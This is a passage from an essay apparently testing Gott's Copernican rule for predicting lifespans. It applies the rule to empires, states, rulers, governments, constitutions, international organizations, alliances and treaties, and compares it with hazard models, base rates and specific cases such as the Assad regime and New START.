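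The curve fits all fourteen empires in the study, but this is weak evidence that empires age, because all had already risen and fallen and each has its own fitted values. Roman and colleagues also smoothed out abrupt losses, treating them as probable quirks of the records. These included Portugal's loss of 90 per cent of its territory between 1820 and 1822, which was real, since Brazil declared its independence in 1822.

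Ciliberti measured an empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to a maximum size and stayed there until they ended. Those that lasted longer shrank over roughly the last fifth of their lives. Shrinking may therefore be a useful sign that an old empire is nearing its end, but a young empire that isn't shrinking could still end soon. These patterns can't be used to estimate how much time an empire has left, because Ciliberti measured each empire's progress as a fraction of its total life, which is known only after it ends.

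### States since 1816

Scheffer argues that the mechanisms that destabilized premodern states still operate. But the risk that a modern state will disappear has changed so much from one period to another that premodern life tables are a poor guide to it.

The number of states depends on the definition. The Correlates of War project, the standard source in international relations, counts 23 in 1820 because it requires diplomatic representation by both Britain and France. A broader definition gives about 219, according to *Before Colonization*, a review in Asian Review of Books of a book by the political scientists Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths. Using an earlier version of their data, Griffiths and Butcher (2013) found in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816--2011* that the number of states fell until 1912 and has multiplied since 1945. The second version, described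 in *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020), contains 482 states between 1816 and 2016. About 195 exist today, so nearly 290 have ended.

Many states ended together. Nine of the states that Butcher and Griffiths added in the second version of their dataset ended on 18 August 1866, when Prussia and its allies signed the treaty that led to the North German Confederation. They included Lübeck, a free city since 1226, and Schaumburg-Lippe, which dated from the 1640s. A rule based on age would have predicted about three times as much remaining time for Lübeck as for Schaumburg-Lippe.

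Colonial conquest had the same effect over a longer period. Of the 120 entries that Butcher and Griffiths added, 27 have a start date after 1816, so their full lifespans are on record. (For older states, the main start date is 1816.) Of these 27, 18 ended between 1881 and 1909, at ages from 5 to 75, which shows that the date mattered more than their age. The median lifespan of the 27 is 35 years, but they are mostly small states that earlier lists had missed, and all of them ended, so the median is a poor guide to states in general.

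Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, finds that conquest and occupation virtually stopped ending states after 1945. In *State Death*, Fazal attributes the fate of states largely to geography and changing norms about conquest. If a dozen states have ended since 1945, out of an average of about 150, the yearly hazard would be about 0.1 per cent and the median remaining life nearly 700 years. A state that became independent in 1960 would then have about a 6 per cent chance of ending within the next 66 years. The chance would be about 20 per cent with the hazard of Ciliberti's empires, and 50 per cent under the Copernican rule. The 6 per cent figure assumes that the norm against conquest will hold.

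Location stands out among the predictors of a state's end. Fazal finds that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are much more likely to die, because each rival fears that the other will take them first. A state's power has little to do with its survival. Lemke's *How States Die* (2025) tests these claims on a wider class that includes "territorial contenders", groups that control a populated territory without diplomatic recognition. The chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* strongly supports the finding about buffer states, and the book also finds no relation between a state's strength and its death. According to a review by Gleditsch, the norm of sovereignty after 1945 seems to have reduced the death rate of contenders more than that of recognized states.

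According to *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization*, indirect evidence suggests that modern states with a longer history are stronger and less prone to destabilization, but few researchers have studied the link directly. Younger states usually have less fiscal capacity, which may explain part of the link. This evidence concerns unrest, though, and a state can survive riots and several changes of government.

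The definition of state death is as disputed for modern states as for ancient ones. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, define it as the formal loss of control over foreign policy. Lemke counts Somalia in 1991 and Iraq in 2003 as deaths, although both remained on the map. Gleditsch notes that Lemke also includes cases in which a territorial contender replaces a government, and wonders whether other regime changes should then count too. Butcher and Griffiths treat the Soviet Union as having survived in changed form as Russia, which would leave Gott's forecast for the Soviet Union unresolved.

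## Governments, rulers and constitutions

Governments and rulers are easier to date than states because someone usually records the day one leader replaces another. They also have obvious time scales, since a monarch's lifespan limits the reign and most elected governments must hold an election by a date set in law. Gott nevertheless used them for his largest test of his rule.

### Gott's 313 leaders

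On 27 May 1993, the date of the Broadway test, 313 world leaders were in power. Gott gave each a 95 per cent interval for their remaining time in power, based only on how long they had already held it. By 2007 all but one of the forecasts had been settled, and Gott reported a success rate of 94.55 per cent, which corresponds to 295 correct forecasts out of 312. Depending on the last forecast, the final rate would be 94.2 or 94.6 per cent.

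The count assumes that nobody still in office would serve past the age of 100. Without such a limit, a leader who had already ruled for twenty years in 1993 would have an upper bound of 780 more years, and the forecast would remain unresolved for as long as he stayed in office. The assumption is harmless, but it uses knowledge of human lifespans, which the rule ignores. Elizabeth II was 67 in 1993 and had reigned for 41 years, so the rule gave her an even chance of still being queen at 108. Caves makes the same point with a woman on her fiftieth birthday, who has a one in three chance of living past 150 under the rule.

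As with Broadway shows, a snapshot should give about this success rate however age affects survival, provided that new members arrive at a steady rate. Leaders had not arrived steadily before 1993, because the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had broken up less than two years earlier and the new states had new presidents, but this hardly affects so wide an interval. Testing whether time in office affects how much longer a ruler lasts requires following one kind of ruler at a time.

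### Emperors

The longest series covers China's emperors from 221 BC to 1911. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, found that their reigns ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. The median remaining reign was therefore ten years, whether an emperor was in his second year or his fortieth. The Copernican estimate would be about right for an emperor who had reigned for ten years, ten times too short after one year, and four times too long after forty.

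The distribution stayed the same for more than two thousand years, so a forecaster under the Qing could have used a life table of Han emperors. Haywood and colleagues also found, more surprisingly, that the length of a reign did not depend on the emperor's age when he came to the throne. If old age had usually ended reigns, emperors who took the throne at five would presumably have reigned longer than those who took it at fifty.

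The Roman evidence is mixed. Khmaladze, Brownrigg and Haywood (2007), in *Brittle power*, concluded that Roman reigns were also exponentially distributed. But *Efficiency of Exponentiality Tests Based on a Special Property of Exponential Distribution* (2016) reports that several standard tests reject an exponential curve for the full list of 76 western emperors from Augustus to Theodosius I. The curve had fitted better for only the 53 emperors from Nerva onwards. One possible reason is that reigns in the chaotic third century ended at a different rate from those before and after. The mixture mechanism that Ord describes would then make the risk of a reign ending appear to fall with its length in the pooled list, even if that risk was constant within each period.

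Joseph Saleh, who teaches aerospace engineering at Georgia Tech, studied when Roman emperors died violently, using an approach that treated them like machine parts (Georgia Tech, 2020). His 2019 study covered 69 emperors up to AD 395, of whom 43 died violently. According to Live Science's *Roman Emperors Were More Likely Than Gladiators to Die Gruesome Deaths*, the risk fell over the early years of a reign, levelled off for about four years, and rose again from the twelfth. Saleh compared the early deaths to failures caused by a design flaw, and the late ones, when new enemies appear or old ones regroup, to parts wearing out.

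Ramos, Costa and colleagues (2020) refitted the same data in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*. They objected that Saleh's curve implies that every emperor would eventually have died violently, whereas in their own model about a quarter never would have. The risk in their model still falls at first and then jumps, at thirteen years. When they added the Byzantine emperors, for a total of 175, the share who would never have died violently rose to 40 per cent and the model needed several more turning points.

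On either model, an age rule would have been most misleading around the twelfth year, when it would have given an emperor better prospects than at any earlier point in his reign. I would not rely on this much, because the late rise in Saleh's curve comes from a component with a weight of 12.4 per cent, or eight or nine men. The two studies also cover murder, suicide and death in battle, whereas an age rule forecasts the end of a reign by any cause, so the risk of a reign ending could still have been roughly constant.

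A contemporary could instead have based a prediction on how an emperor came to power. Ramos and colleagues found that emperors who inherited the throne ruled longer than those who seized it or owed it to the senate, a difference too large to attribute to chance. An emperor's birthplace made no difference.

### Modern leaders and cabinets

The best evidence for a Lindy effect among rulers comes from Africa. In *Time and Power in Africa* (1989), Bienen and van de Walle applied life tables and hazard models to the continent's leaders and found that the risk of losing power fell with time in office. Time in office was also the best predictor of that risk, and characteristics of the country or the leader made little difference.

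This result is as favourable to an age rule as any in the classes covered so far. But it supports only the broad version of the Lindy effect, and it describes the decades after independence, when personal rule was common and few leaders faced contested elections. Two years after the article appeared, Moussa Traoré of Mali, Mathieu Kérékou of Benin and Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia all lost power, Traoré in a coup and the other two in elections. In early 1989 they had ruled for 20, 16 and 24 years respectively. These three cases don't show how common such losses were, and Omar Bongo of Gabon, in power since 1967, stayed until his death in 2009. But the end of the Cold War raised the risk for many long-serving rulers at once, and this could not be foreseen from their years in office.

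Researchers have disagreed about whether a cabinet's risk of collapse in a parliamentary democracy is constant or rises the longer the cabinet lasts. In 1990 Gary King, James Alt and two colleagues modelled how long cabinets last, using seven features of each cabinet and of the bargaining that produced it. Given those features, they treated the risk as constant throughout a cabinet's life. Paul Warwick and Stephen Easton replied that the risk rises. In *Transfers of Governmental Power* (1994), Alt and King re-estimated the risk with data on both cabinets and leaders. They found that it was constant for cabinets over the range of durations that mattered most to the theory. For leaders in countries with cabinet government, they found that if the risk was not constant, it was more likely to rise than fall.

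None of these findings shows that a cabinet's expected remaining time grows with its age. They are consistent with the African result if institutions explain the difference. A prime minister depends on a majority that can withdraw its support at any time, while a dictator may spend his first years removing the people who could overthrow him.

Leaders who came to power irregularly, for instance by coup, were also more likely to leave irregularly. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* reports that between 1945 and 2015, 158 of 308 such leaders (51 per cent) did so, compared with 14.5 per cent of the 1,472 who entered by regular means.

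### Two Conservative governments aged fourteen

The British Conservatives provide a direct comparison, because they have twice reached fourteen years in government in recent decades. The first time, *Rise and Fall* (1993), a letter to Nature by the mathematicians Landsberg, Dewynne and Please, applied Gott's formula to the government that Margaret Thatcher had formed in 1979. The 95 per cent interval for its remaining time in office ran from about four months to 546 years. Labour won the election of 1 May 1997, about three and a half years after the forecast, which Gott counts as a success.

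That date was outside the rule's 50 per cent interval, which began nearly five years ahead, and under the rule the government had only a 20 per cent chance of ending so soon. Anyone who followed British politics could have made a better forecast. The last election had been in April 1992 and Parliament could not sit for more than five years, so the government had to hold an election by the spring of 1997. A forecaster then had only to estimate the chance that it would lose.

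Fisher (2023), in *Why governments lose*, finds that British governments tend to win elections unless there has been an economic crisis, meaning a recession or a forced devaluation. After a crisis, the governing party can often avoid defeat by replacing the prime minister. The last column of this table counts only elections held by 1993.

| Since the previous election | Won and lost, 1922–2019 | Won and lost, 1922–1992 |
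|---|---|---|
| No economic crisis | 10 won, 3 lost | 5 won, 3 lost |
| Crisis, same prime minister | 2 won, 9 lost | 2 won, 7 lost |
| Crisis, then a political change of prime minister | 3 won, none lost | 3 won, none lost |

Britain had been forced out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in September 1992. If the Conservatives kept John Major, the record up to then suggested they would lose, as had happened in seven of nine cases. This somewhat overstates the predictive value of Fisher's pattern, because he worked it out thirty years later to explain the past, not to forecast. Still, a forecaster in 1993 could have known without the exact table that a deeply unpopular government had to fight an election within four years.

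Informed forecasts become much sharper close to an election. Crewe (1997), in *Confessions of an errant tipster*, reports that the final polls before the 1997 British general election all implied a Labour majority well above 100, and that spread betting in the City of London implied 107 on the day. The actual majority was 179. On the morning of the vote, the Copernican rule gave the Conservative government about one chance in a thousand of ending within the week.

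By June 2024 the Conservatives had again been in government for fourteen years, but this time an election was weeks away. Western News (2024) published a forecast of 381 seats for Labour and 186 for the Conservatives. Labour won 411 and the Conservatives 121. Because the government's age was almost the same, the rule gives the same forecast for June 2024 as for September 1993, when the government had 43 months left rather than less than one.

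Elections also make the hazard vary in a way that no age rule can match. Governments won 15 of Fisher's 27 elections, or 56 per cent. Suppose that a government has this chance of winning every election and that every parliament runs for five years. A government that has just won then has a 56 per cent chance of surviving the next election and a 31 per cent chance of surviving the next two, so its median remaining life is ten years. On the eve of the next election the median is five years, and if the government wins, it returns to ten. The Copernican estimate, by contrast, rises by a year every year. Caves would restrict Gott's rule to things with no identifiable time scale, and compulsory elections give governments one.

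A legal end date can change, though. In 2011 the Fixed-term Parliaments Act set British elections five years apart. The parliament elected in 2015 was due to last until 2020 but ended in 2017, when MPs voted for an early election, and the next one ended in 2019. Parliament repealed the act in 2022.

### The coalition of 2010

When the act was new, the political scientist Chris Hanretty forecast when the government that had passed it would end. That government was a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats formed in May 2010. Coalitions are unusual in Britain, so there was little domestic record, and Hanretty used data on western European governments. He fitted a Weibull regression, which estimates how the hazard changes with age while allowing for other variables. These included whether a government had a majority, how ideologically close its parties were, how many parties sat in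 parliament, whether the prime minister could dissolve parliament and how long a government could legally last.

On 23 February 2012, Hanretty gave the coalition government a one in three chance of completing its five years (*The Coalition Government has only a 1 in 3 chance of lasting*, 2012). The best single prediction for its fall was October 2014. Under the old rules on dissolution, the prediction would have been spring 2014.

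The coalition was then 1.8 years old and had 3.2 years to go. The Copernican chance of lasting that much longer is 1.8 divided by 5, or 36 per cent, almost the same as the figure Hanretty got from a regression with more than a dozen variables.

Hanretty's model and the Copernican rule give matching chances of completing the term at this date but not at other ages, because the risk of collapse changes differently over time. In Hanretty's model, the risk was negligible for the first two years and rose steeply between the fourth and fifth years, whereas under the Copernican rule it is highest at the start and falls from then on.

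| Date | Age of the coalition | Copernican rule | Hanretty's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | 1 year | 20% | about a third |
| February 2012 | 1.8 years | 36% | a third |
| May 2014 | 4 years | 80% | between a third and two thirds |

The figures for 2011 and 2014 follow from the shape of Hanretty's curve as he described it. They are not forecasts he published.

The coalition lasted until the election of May 2015, and it ended because the Conservatives won a majority of their own. Hanretty's forecast was about seven months too early, and the rule's median date, December 2013, was seventeen months too early. The betting markets did best, implying in February 2012 a two in three chance that the election would not come until 2015, which Hanretty thought rather bullish. One case is not enough to rank the three methods, since outcomes that a well-made model gives a one in three chance should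 still happen a third of the time. But the bettors may have given the new fixed election date more weight than a model trained mostly on countries and years without one.

Hanretty noted that such models sometimes predict that ordinary single-party British cabinets will last far beyond the legal maximum of five years. An informed forecast can therefore also run past a known end date unless the modeller sets that date as a hard limit.

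### Democracies and dictatorships

*Time and Regime Change* (Wilson, 2019) uses "political regime" to mean the set of institutions that make and enforce laws. A regime can survive many changes of government. Wilson's survey of the research finds that the risk of failure varies by regime type, historical period and region. Military dictatorships tend to be shorter-lived, because officers who fear a split in the army can return to barracks. The political scientist Barbara Geddes found in 1999 that military regimes lasted about nine years on average, those built around one person about fifteen, and single-party regimes about twenty-three.

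The most informative study of how age affects the survival of democracies is *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), by Przeworski, Alvarez, Cheibub and Limongi. They found that a democracy's yearly risk of collapse falls as it gets older, which is what people usually mean by consolidation. But when they allowed for income, a democracy was about equally likely to collapse at any age. Older democracies had looked safer because their countries had grown richer as they aged.

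The expected life of a democracy rose steeply with income. It was about 8.5 years in a country with an income per head below $1,000 (in 1985 dollars), 16 years between $1,000 and $2,000, 33 years between $2,000 and $4,000, and 100 years between $4,000 and $6,000. If the hazard is constant, the median remaining life is about six years in the poorest group and 69 in the richest of the four. The Copernican median estimate for a ten-year-old democracy is ten more years in both groups.

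Milan Svolik's 2008 study of the same question used a different method and reached a compatible answer. He assumed that some democracies have consolidated and are close to safe, while others survive only because nothing has yet gone wrong. Income, the type of executive and the kind of dictatorship that preceded it determine which group a democracy belongs to. Economic recessions affect only the second group. This is another mixture of sturdy and fragile members, and income is a major factor in telling them apart.

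### Forecasting instability

Jack Goldstone and colleagues described the best-known general forecasting model in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010). It predicts, two years ahead, the onset of civil wars, genocides and violent or sudden collapses of democratic institutions. It uses only four variables: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries and state-led discrimination against minorities. The model distinguished countries heading for a crisis from stable ones with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

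None of the four is the age of the regime or the government. Age may matter indirectly, because partial democracies with factional politics had by far the highest risk and many of them are young. But a forecaster who knows a regime's type and the conditions around it apparently gains little from also knowing its age.

Crises, like bankruptcies, are rare, so a model with 80 per cent accuracy improves on the base rate but leaves most of the uncertainty in place. If three of 160 countries enter a crisis in a given year, and the model correctly classifies 80 per cent of both these countries and the rest, it will flag two or three of the three, along with about 31 countries that stay calm. A flagged country then has about a 7 per cent chance of a crisis, compared with 2 per cent for a country picked at random and half a per cent for one the model does not flag.

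Later forecasts draw on V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg in which thousands of scholars rate the political institutions of nearly every country. In 2019 Richard Morgan, Andreas Beger and Adam Glynn used its data to estimate each country's chance of slipping towards autocracy within two years, by combining several machine-learning models. Such forecasts cover democratic decline but not the fall of a dictatorship.

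### The Assad family in Syria

Hafez al-Assad seized power in Syria in November 1970 and died in office in June 2000. Parliament then lowered the minimum age for a president to 34, the age of his son Bashar, who succeeded him. Rebels took Damascus on 8 December 2024, and Bashar fled to Russia.

In December 2023 the Assad family had ruled Syria for 53 years. The Copernican formula gave a 1 in 54 chance, just under 2 per cent, that its rule would end within a year. The family fell in December 2024, before the start of the 95 per cent interval, which ran from April 2025 to some two thousand years later. An estimate made in May 1993, when Gott's paper appeared, would have been much better. The family had then ruled for 22.5 years, so the 50 per cent interval was 7.5 to 67.5 more years, and it ruled for another 31.5.

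The failure in 2023 does not refute the rule. For anything that lasts 54 years, an interval calculated in the last sixteen months will miss the end date, and if the rule were right about such regimes, one in 54 of them would fall each year. It is more useful to ask whether other evidence justified a higher estimate of that risk.

Base rates would have slightly raised the estimated chance of the Assad regime ending. If regimes built around one person last fifteen years on average and face a constant risk of ending, about 6 per cent of them end each year. For single-party regimes the figure is 4 per cent. How each ruler took power would have been a misleading guide to how he left it, since Hafez came to power by coup and died in office, while Bashar succeeded under the regime's own rules and had to flee.

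The Fragile States Index, which the Fund for Peace compiles from expert judgments and other data, had ranked Syria among the ten most fragile states since 2015 and among the top five in both 2023 and 2024. A ranking that stays this high for years doesn't indicate when a regime will fall. Goldstone's model forecasts the start of a crisis, and Syria had been in one since 2011. None of these tools estimates the chance that an old dictatorship already at war will collapse in a particular year.

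Most governments in the region had concluded that Assad had won, and the Arab League readmitted Syria in May 2023. But his protectors grew weaker in 2024, because Russia's forces were tied down in Ukraine and Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for him. A forecaster who thought the regime depended on those two allies would have had reason to lower its estimated chance of survival that autumn, while one who considered only its age would have raised that estimate slightly every month.

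The estimate also depended on which age was used. The front lines had been nearly frozen since Russia and Turkey agreed a ceasefire in March 2020. In December 2023 that stalemate was 3.75 years old, and the Copernican rule gave it a 21 per cent chance of ending within a year, more than ten times the figure for the dynasty. The stalemate did end within the year, and the dynasty fell with it. The rule does not specify beforehand whether to use the age of the family's rule, the president's 23 years in office or the age of the ceasefire.

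### Constitutions

Bashar al-Assad replaced his father's 1973 constitution in 2012, and the Syrian regime fell when the new one was twelve years old. Such a short life is fairly typical for a constitution. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, uses data on national constitutions written since 1789 and finds that about 7 per cent do not last two years. Half are gone by eighteen years, and 19 per cent remain at fifty.

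Those three figures are enough for the rough life table below. It assumes a steady rate of loss between the known points, and the last row assumes that the rate continues after fifty.

| Age of the constitution | Copernican rule | Median remaining life | Chance of doubling its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 more | about 18 more | about 93% |
| 18 years | 18 more | about 23 more | about 58% |
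| 50 years | 50 more | about 23 more | about 22% |

Close to 4 per cent of constitutions under eighteen years old end each year, compared with about 3 per cent of those between eighteen and fifty, so constitutions show at most a weak Lindy effect. The Copernican rule greatly underestimates how long new constitutions will last and is roughly right for those about twenty years old. It probably overestimates how long old ones will last, though three data points cannot rule out a small group that lasts almost indefinitely. The constitutions of the United States (1789), Norway (1814) and Belgium (1831) are still in force.

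Constitutions lasted about 12 years on average in Latin America and 10 in Africa, but 32 in western Europe. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton also attribute part of the difference to the constitutions themselves, which last longer if they are easier to amend, more detailed and drafted with a wider range of groups involved. A forecaster could know all of this on the day a constitution takes effect, when its age is zero and the Copernican rule can't yet give a useful estimate.

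A flexible constitution can be amended so much that it is unclear whether the original has ended. Hungary adopted a communist constitution in 1949 and amended it in 1989, leaving little of the original text. In 2010, the Copernican rule would have given an estimate of 61 more years counting from 1949, or 21 counting from 1989, but a new constitution replaced it at the start of 2012.

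## Treaties, alliances and international organizations

Governments can rewrite an international agreement, as Hungary rewrote its constitution, or neglect it for decades, without formally ending it. Estimates based only on age also leave out the rules many agreements contain for their own ending, such as an expiry date or a notice period for withdrawal. The risk of ending falls after the first few decades for intergovernmental organizations but rises with age for military alliances.

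### How an agreement ends

An agreement with a fixed term expires when the term runs out, unless the parties extend it. The treaty behind the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union, expired in 2002 after fifty years. A party can also withdraw, and *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) describes clauses that allow this as pervasive. A single withdrawal ends a treaty between two countries but not one among a hundred. Governments may also replace one agreement with another, as when the United Nations took over from the League of Nations. A serious breach can end an agreement too, as Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938 ended the alliance between them. An agreement can also fall into disuse while it is still formally in force, which lawyers call desuetude.

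*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) gives the most complete count of such endings. It covers 561 organizations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent secretariat. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had ended. Successors replaced 61, members dissolved 58, 48 fell into disuse, 40 merged with or joined another body, and only four expired.

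If replacements and mergers count as survival, about half of these deaths are no longer counted and the share of organizations that ended falls to roughly 20 per cent. When all endings count, European organizations have about seven times the hazard of global ones. When replacements and mergers are excluded, that gap is no longer statistically significant, and security organizations stand out as fragile instead, because governments seldom replace them.

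An organization's end is hardest to date when it falls into disuse. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 economic organizations between 1948 and 2013. Gray counted an organization as dead if the standard yearbook did not list it or listed it as inactive, and as a "zombie" if it still met but its members traded less with one another than expected from their size, distance and common language. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead, so counting zombies as ended raises the share that had ended from a tenth to nearly a half. Trade is a crude test, as Gray concedes. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), for example, did little for trade but developed what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping arrangements.

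Zombie organizations can also revive. The Arab Maghreb Union, founded in the late 1980s, stopped holding full meetings in 1994 and did not hold another until 2012. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni follows the usual convention of counting an organization as dead after ten years without activity. Under a strict reading of that rule, the union would have died in 2004. Conversely, one widely used dataset treats the Organization of Central American States as existing continuously from 1951 to 1992, although it folded after 1973 and re-emerged under another name in 1993. Its lifespan is therefore either 22 years or more than 40, depending on which end date is used.

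### Organizations since 1815

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that an organization's risk of ending is highest in its first three decades, then falls, and levels off at about fifty years. This decline is a Lindy effect in the broad sense, but it doesn't start at birth. Every organization in the data was founded at least ten years before the count stopped in 2015, so the count of first-decade endings is complete, at 47 of 561, or 8 per cent. About 64 more ended in their second decade, which is at least 12 per cent of the 514 that entered it. The risk therefore rose before it fell, rather like the liability of adolescence among West German businesses.

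The published figures allow three rough checks of the Copernican rule. Two use the organizations that had survived the First World War and its aftermath and were still functioning after 1929.

| Organizations | Period | Chance of surviving it under the Copernican rule | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that reached age 10 | to age 20 | 50% | about 87% |
| 31 survivors of the First World War, average age 38 in 1929 | 1929–1945 | 70% | 58% |
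| 18 of these that also survived the Second, average age about 54 in 1945 | 1945–2015 | 44% | 78% |

The last two figures for the rule are slightly too high because they apply it to the average age rather than to each organization. Even so, the rule greatly underestimated the survival of ten-year-old organizations and of the eighteen that had survived both world wars. Only four of those eighteen ended in seventy years. If that rate continued, their median remaining life would be about 190 years, compared with a Copernican estimate of about 124 years for one of average age in 2015. The 190-year figure is very uncertain, however, because it rests on only four endings. Many of the eighteen are global technical bodies, such as the International Telecommunication Union (1865) and the Universal Postal Union (1874), so there is little reason to expect a regional trade bloc to last as long.

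The rule overestimated how long organizations would last only for the period that included the Second World War. An organization's survival seems to depend more on the decade than on its age. The share of existing organizations that ended was 29 per cent in the 1940s, 5 per cent in the 1980s and 18 per cent in the 1990s. At the 1940s rate, the median remaining life of an organization would be about 20 years, and at the 1980s rate about 130 years.

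Eilstrup-Sangiovanni is cautious about the effect of age. Few organizations have reached a hundred years, and those that have were founded in a different period from younger ones. They also tend to have more members in more parts of the world, which may protect them. If so, age appears to help because fragile organizations end sooner and leave the sturdier ones behind.

Of the 47 international organizations that existed when the First World War began in 1914, 16 had ended by 1929. For an organization of their average age, the Copernican rule gave about a 40 per cent chance of ending in those fifteen years, which is close to the 34 per cent that did. But the rule couldn't have identified which ones would end, because those that ended averaged 22 years old in 1914 and the survivors averaged 23. Membership and purpose were better guides. Four of the 24 organizations open to all states ended,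 compared with 12 of the 23 that restricted membership. Two of the 19 technical bodies ended, compared with 14 of the other 28.

Forecasting with separate rates for open and restricted organizations would have lowered the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.19. This modest gain is overstated because the rates come from the same 47 cases they were tested on. Over the two centuries, each additional member state was associated with a hazard about 3 per cent lower. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that successful organizations attract members, so a large membership may be partly a result of durability.

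Age did not help predict the fate of economic organizations either. Once Gray controlled for other characteristics, older ones were not significantly more or less likely to be dead or zombies. Better predictors were the secretariat's independence in practice and the attractiveness of its host city as a place to live. Gray measured attractiveness by the hardship supplement the US State Department pays its staff there. The secretariat of the Caribbean Community, for instance, has struggled to fill senior posts in Georgetown, Guyana. A forecaster can look up both facts for a particular organization, but neither helps much in estimating when it will end.

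### Alliances

*Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* (Bennett 1997) applied a hazard model to 207 military alliances and found that they appeared more likely to dissolve the longer they had lasted. One theory it tested predicted the opposite, because alliances develop shared institutions and habits over time. A Lindy or Copernican estimate, which gives older alliances a longer expected remaining life, would also get the relationship backwards.

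Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, distinguished the ways alliances end. They followed 304 bilateral alliances, formed between 1816 and 1989, until the end of 2001.

| What happened to the alliance | Number | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| A party violated or abandoned it | 105 | 8.8 years |
| The parties renegotiated their main obligations | 75 | 14.3 years |
| It ended on schedule | 47 | 7.9 years |
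| A party lost its independence to an outside power | 33 | 11.2 years |
| Still in force, or continued with the same obligations | 44 | not counted |

The 260 alliances that ended lasted about ten and a half years on average. Leeds and Savun give 9.3, which does not agree with their four averages. Alliances that ended on schedule were the shortest-lived, so a short life doesn't show that a partner was unreliable. Counting a renegotiated alliance as the same alliance would remove 75 endings and make the recorded lives longer.

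Leeds and Savun used the kind of hazard model that Simonoff and Ma applied to Broadway, so they don't report how age affects the hazard. The alliances in their model were in force for a total of about 3,900 years, during which roughly 250 ended, so the average hazard was about 6.5 per cent a year. If that hazard were constant, the median remaining life would be between ten and eleven years at any age. The Copernican estimate would then be about right for a ten-year-old alliance, far too short for a new one and about four times too long for one aged forty. If the hazard rises with age, as Bennett found, the error at forty is even larger.

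The strongest predictors are changes since the alliance began. If either partner's share of world power had changed by more than 10 per cent, the risk of an early end, through violation or renegotiation, was 88 per cent higher. A shift in either partner's political institutions, such as a move towards autocracy, raised the risk by 53 per cent, and a marked fall in the outside threat raised it by 62 per cent. The last result depends on how large a fall counts as marked.

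Such changes build up over time. Two countries whose relative power has barely changed after two years may be in very different positions after twenty. This could be one reason older alliances are more likely to end, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Bennett's model already allowed for changes in power and regime.

Some features known when an alliance is signed are associated with its risk of violation. Leeds and Savun found that this risk was 55 per cent lower between two democracies than between two non-democracies. It was 59 per cent lower in alliances between a major and a minor power, and 62 per cent lower if the agreement also covered non-military cooperation. Formal peacetime military coordination was associated with a higher risk, which was about twice as high in the most integrated alliances. Leeds and Savun suspect that some ambitious plans collapse before they are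 fully working, as a 1980 union between Syria and Libya did. They report effects on the hazard rather than forecasting accuracy, so it is unclear how much these features would improve on a simple life table.

### Treaties with and without an end date

New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, came into force on 5 February 2011. It had a term of ten years and permitted one extension of up to five. The two governments extended it by the full five years in February 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

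New START's text set the date it would expire, and only a new agreement could have kept it in force after that. A new treaty would have needed the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate while Russia was at war in Ukraine. Yet a year before the expiry, when New START was fourteen years old, the Copernican rule gave it a 1 in 15 chance of ending within the year and a median remaining life of fourteen years.

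Two older arms treaties had no expiry date. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles. Each allowed a party to leave on six months' notice. The United States gave notice under the ABM Treaty in December 2001 and under the INF Treaty in February 2019.

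| Treaty | In force | Rule's chance, a year before the end, that it would end within the year | What else a forecaster could know at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | 1972–2002 | 3.4% | A new US president had publicly called for moving beyond it |
| INF | 1988–2019 | 3.2% | The United States had accused Russia of violating it since 2014 |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 6.7% | It would expire and could not be extended again |

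Before the United States gave notice that it would withdraw from the ABM and INF treaties, forecasting their end required a judgment about politics, and a careful forecaster might reasonably have put the chance well below a half in either case. Once it gave notice, the end date was nearly certain, but under the rule the chance that the treaty would end within six months was still under 2 per cent.

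An expiry date is less informative when the parties can extend the agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. About 70 per cent of the alliances that Leeds and Savun studied specified a term or conditions for ending, but only 16 per cent ended on schedule. Alliances with such provisions were much more likely to end in renegotiation. In February 2020, New START had a year left to run and could still be extended. The Trump administration left office in January 2021 without agreeing to an extension, and the Biden administration completed one two days before the deadline. A good forecast in 2020 therefore required an estimate of who would win the US election.

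The end date of New START is also somewhat uncertain. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the warhead limits. The treaty lasted nine, twelve or fifteen years, depending on how its end is defined.

### Endings that come together

The United States has been leaving international organizations and agreements in groups. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement. In February he ordered a review of US membership in every intergovernmental organization. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) cite that order in *Exit from International Organizations* as part of a wider run of departures. In July the government announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's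 cultural agency, at the end of 2026. A memorandum of 7 January 2026 listed 66 more organizations and agreements to leave, including the 1992 UN climate convention.

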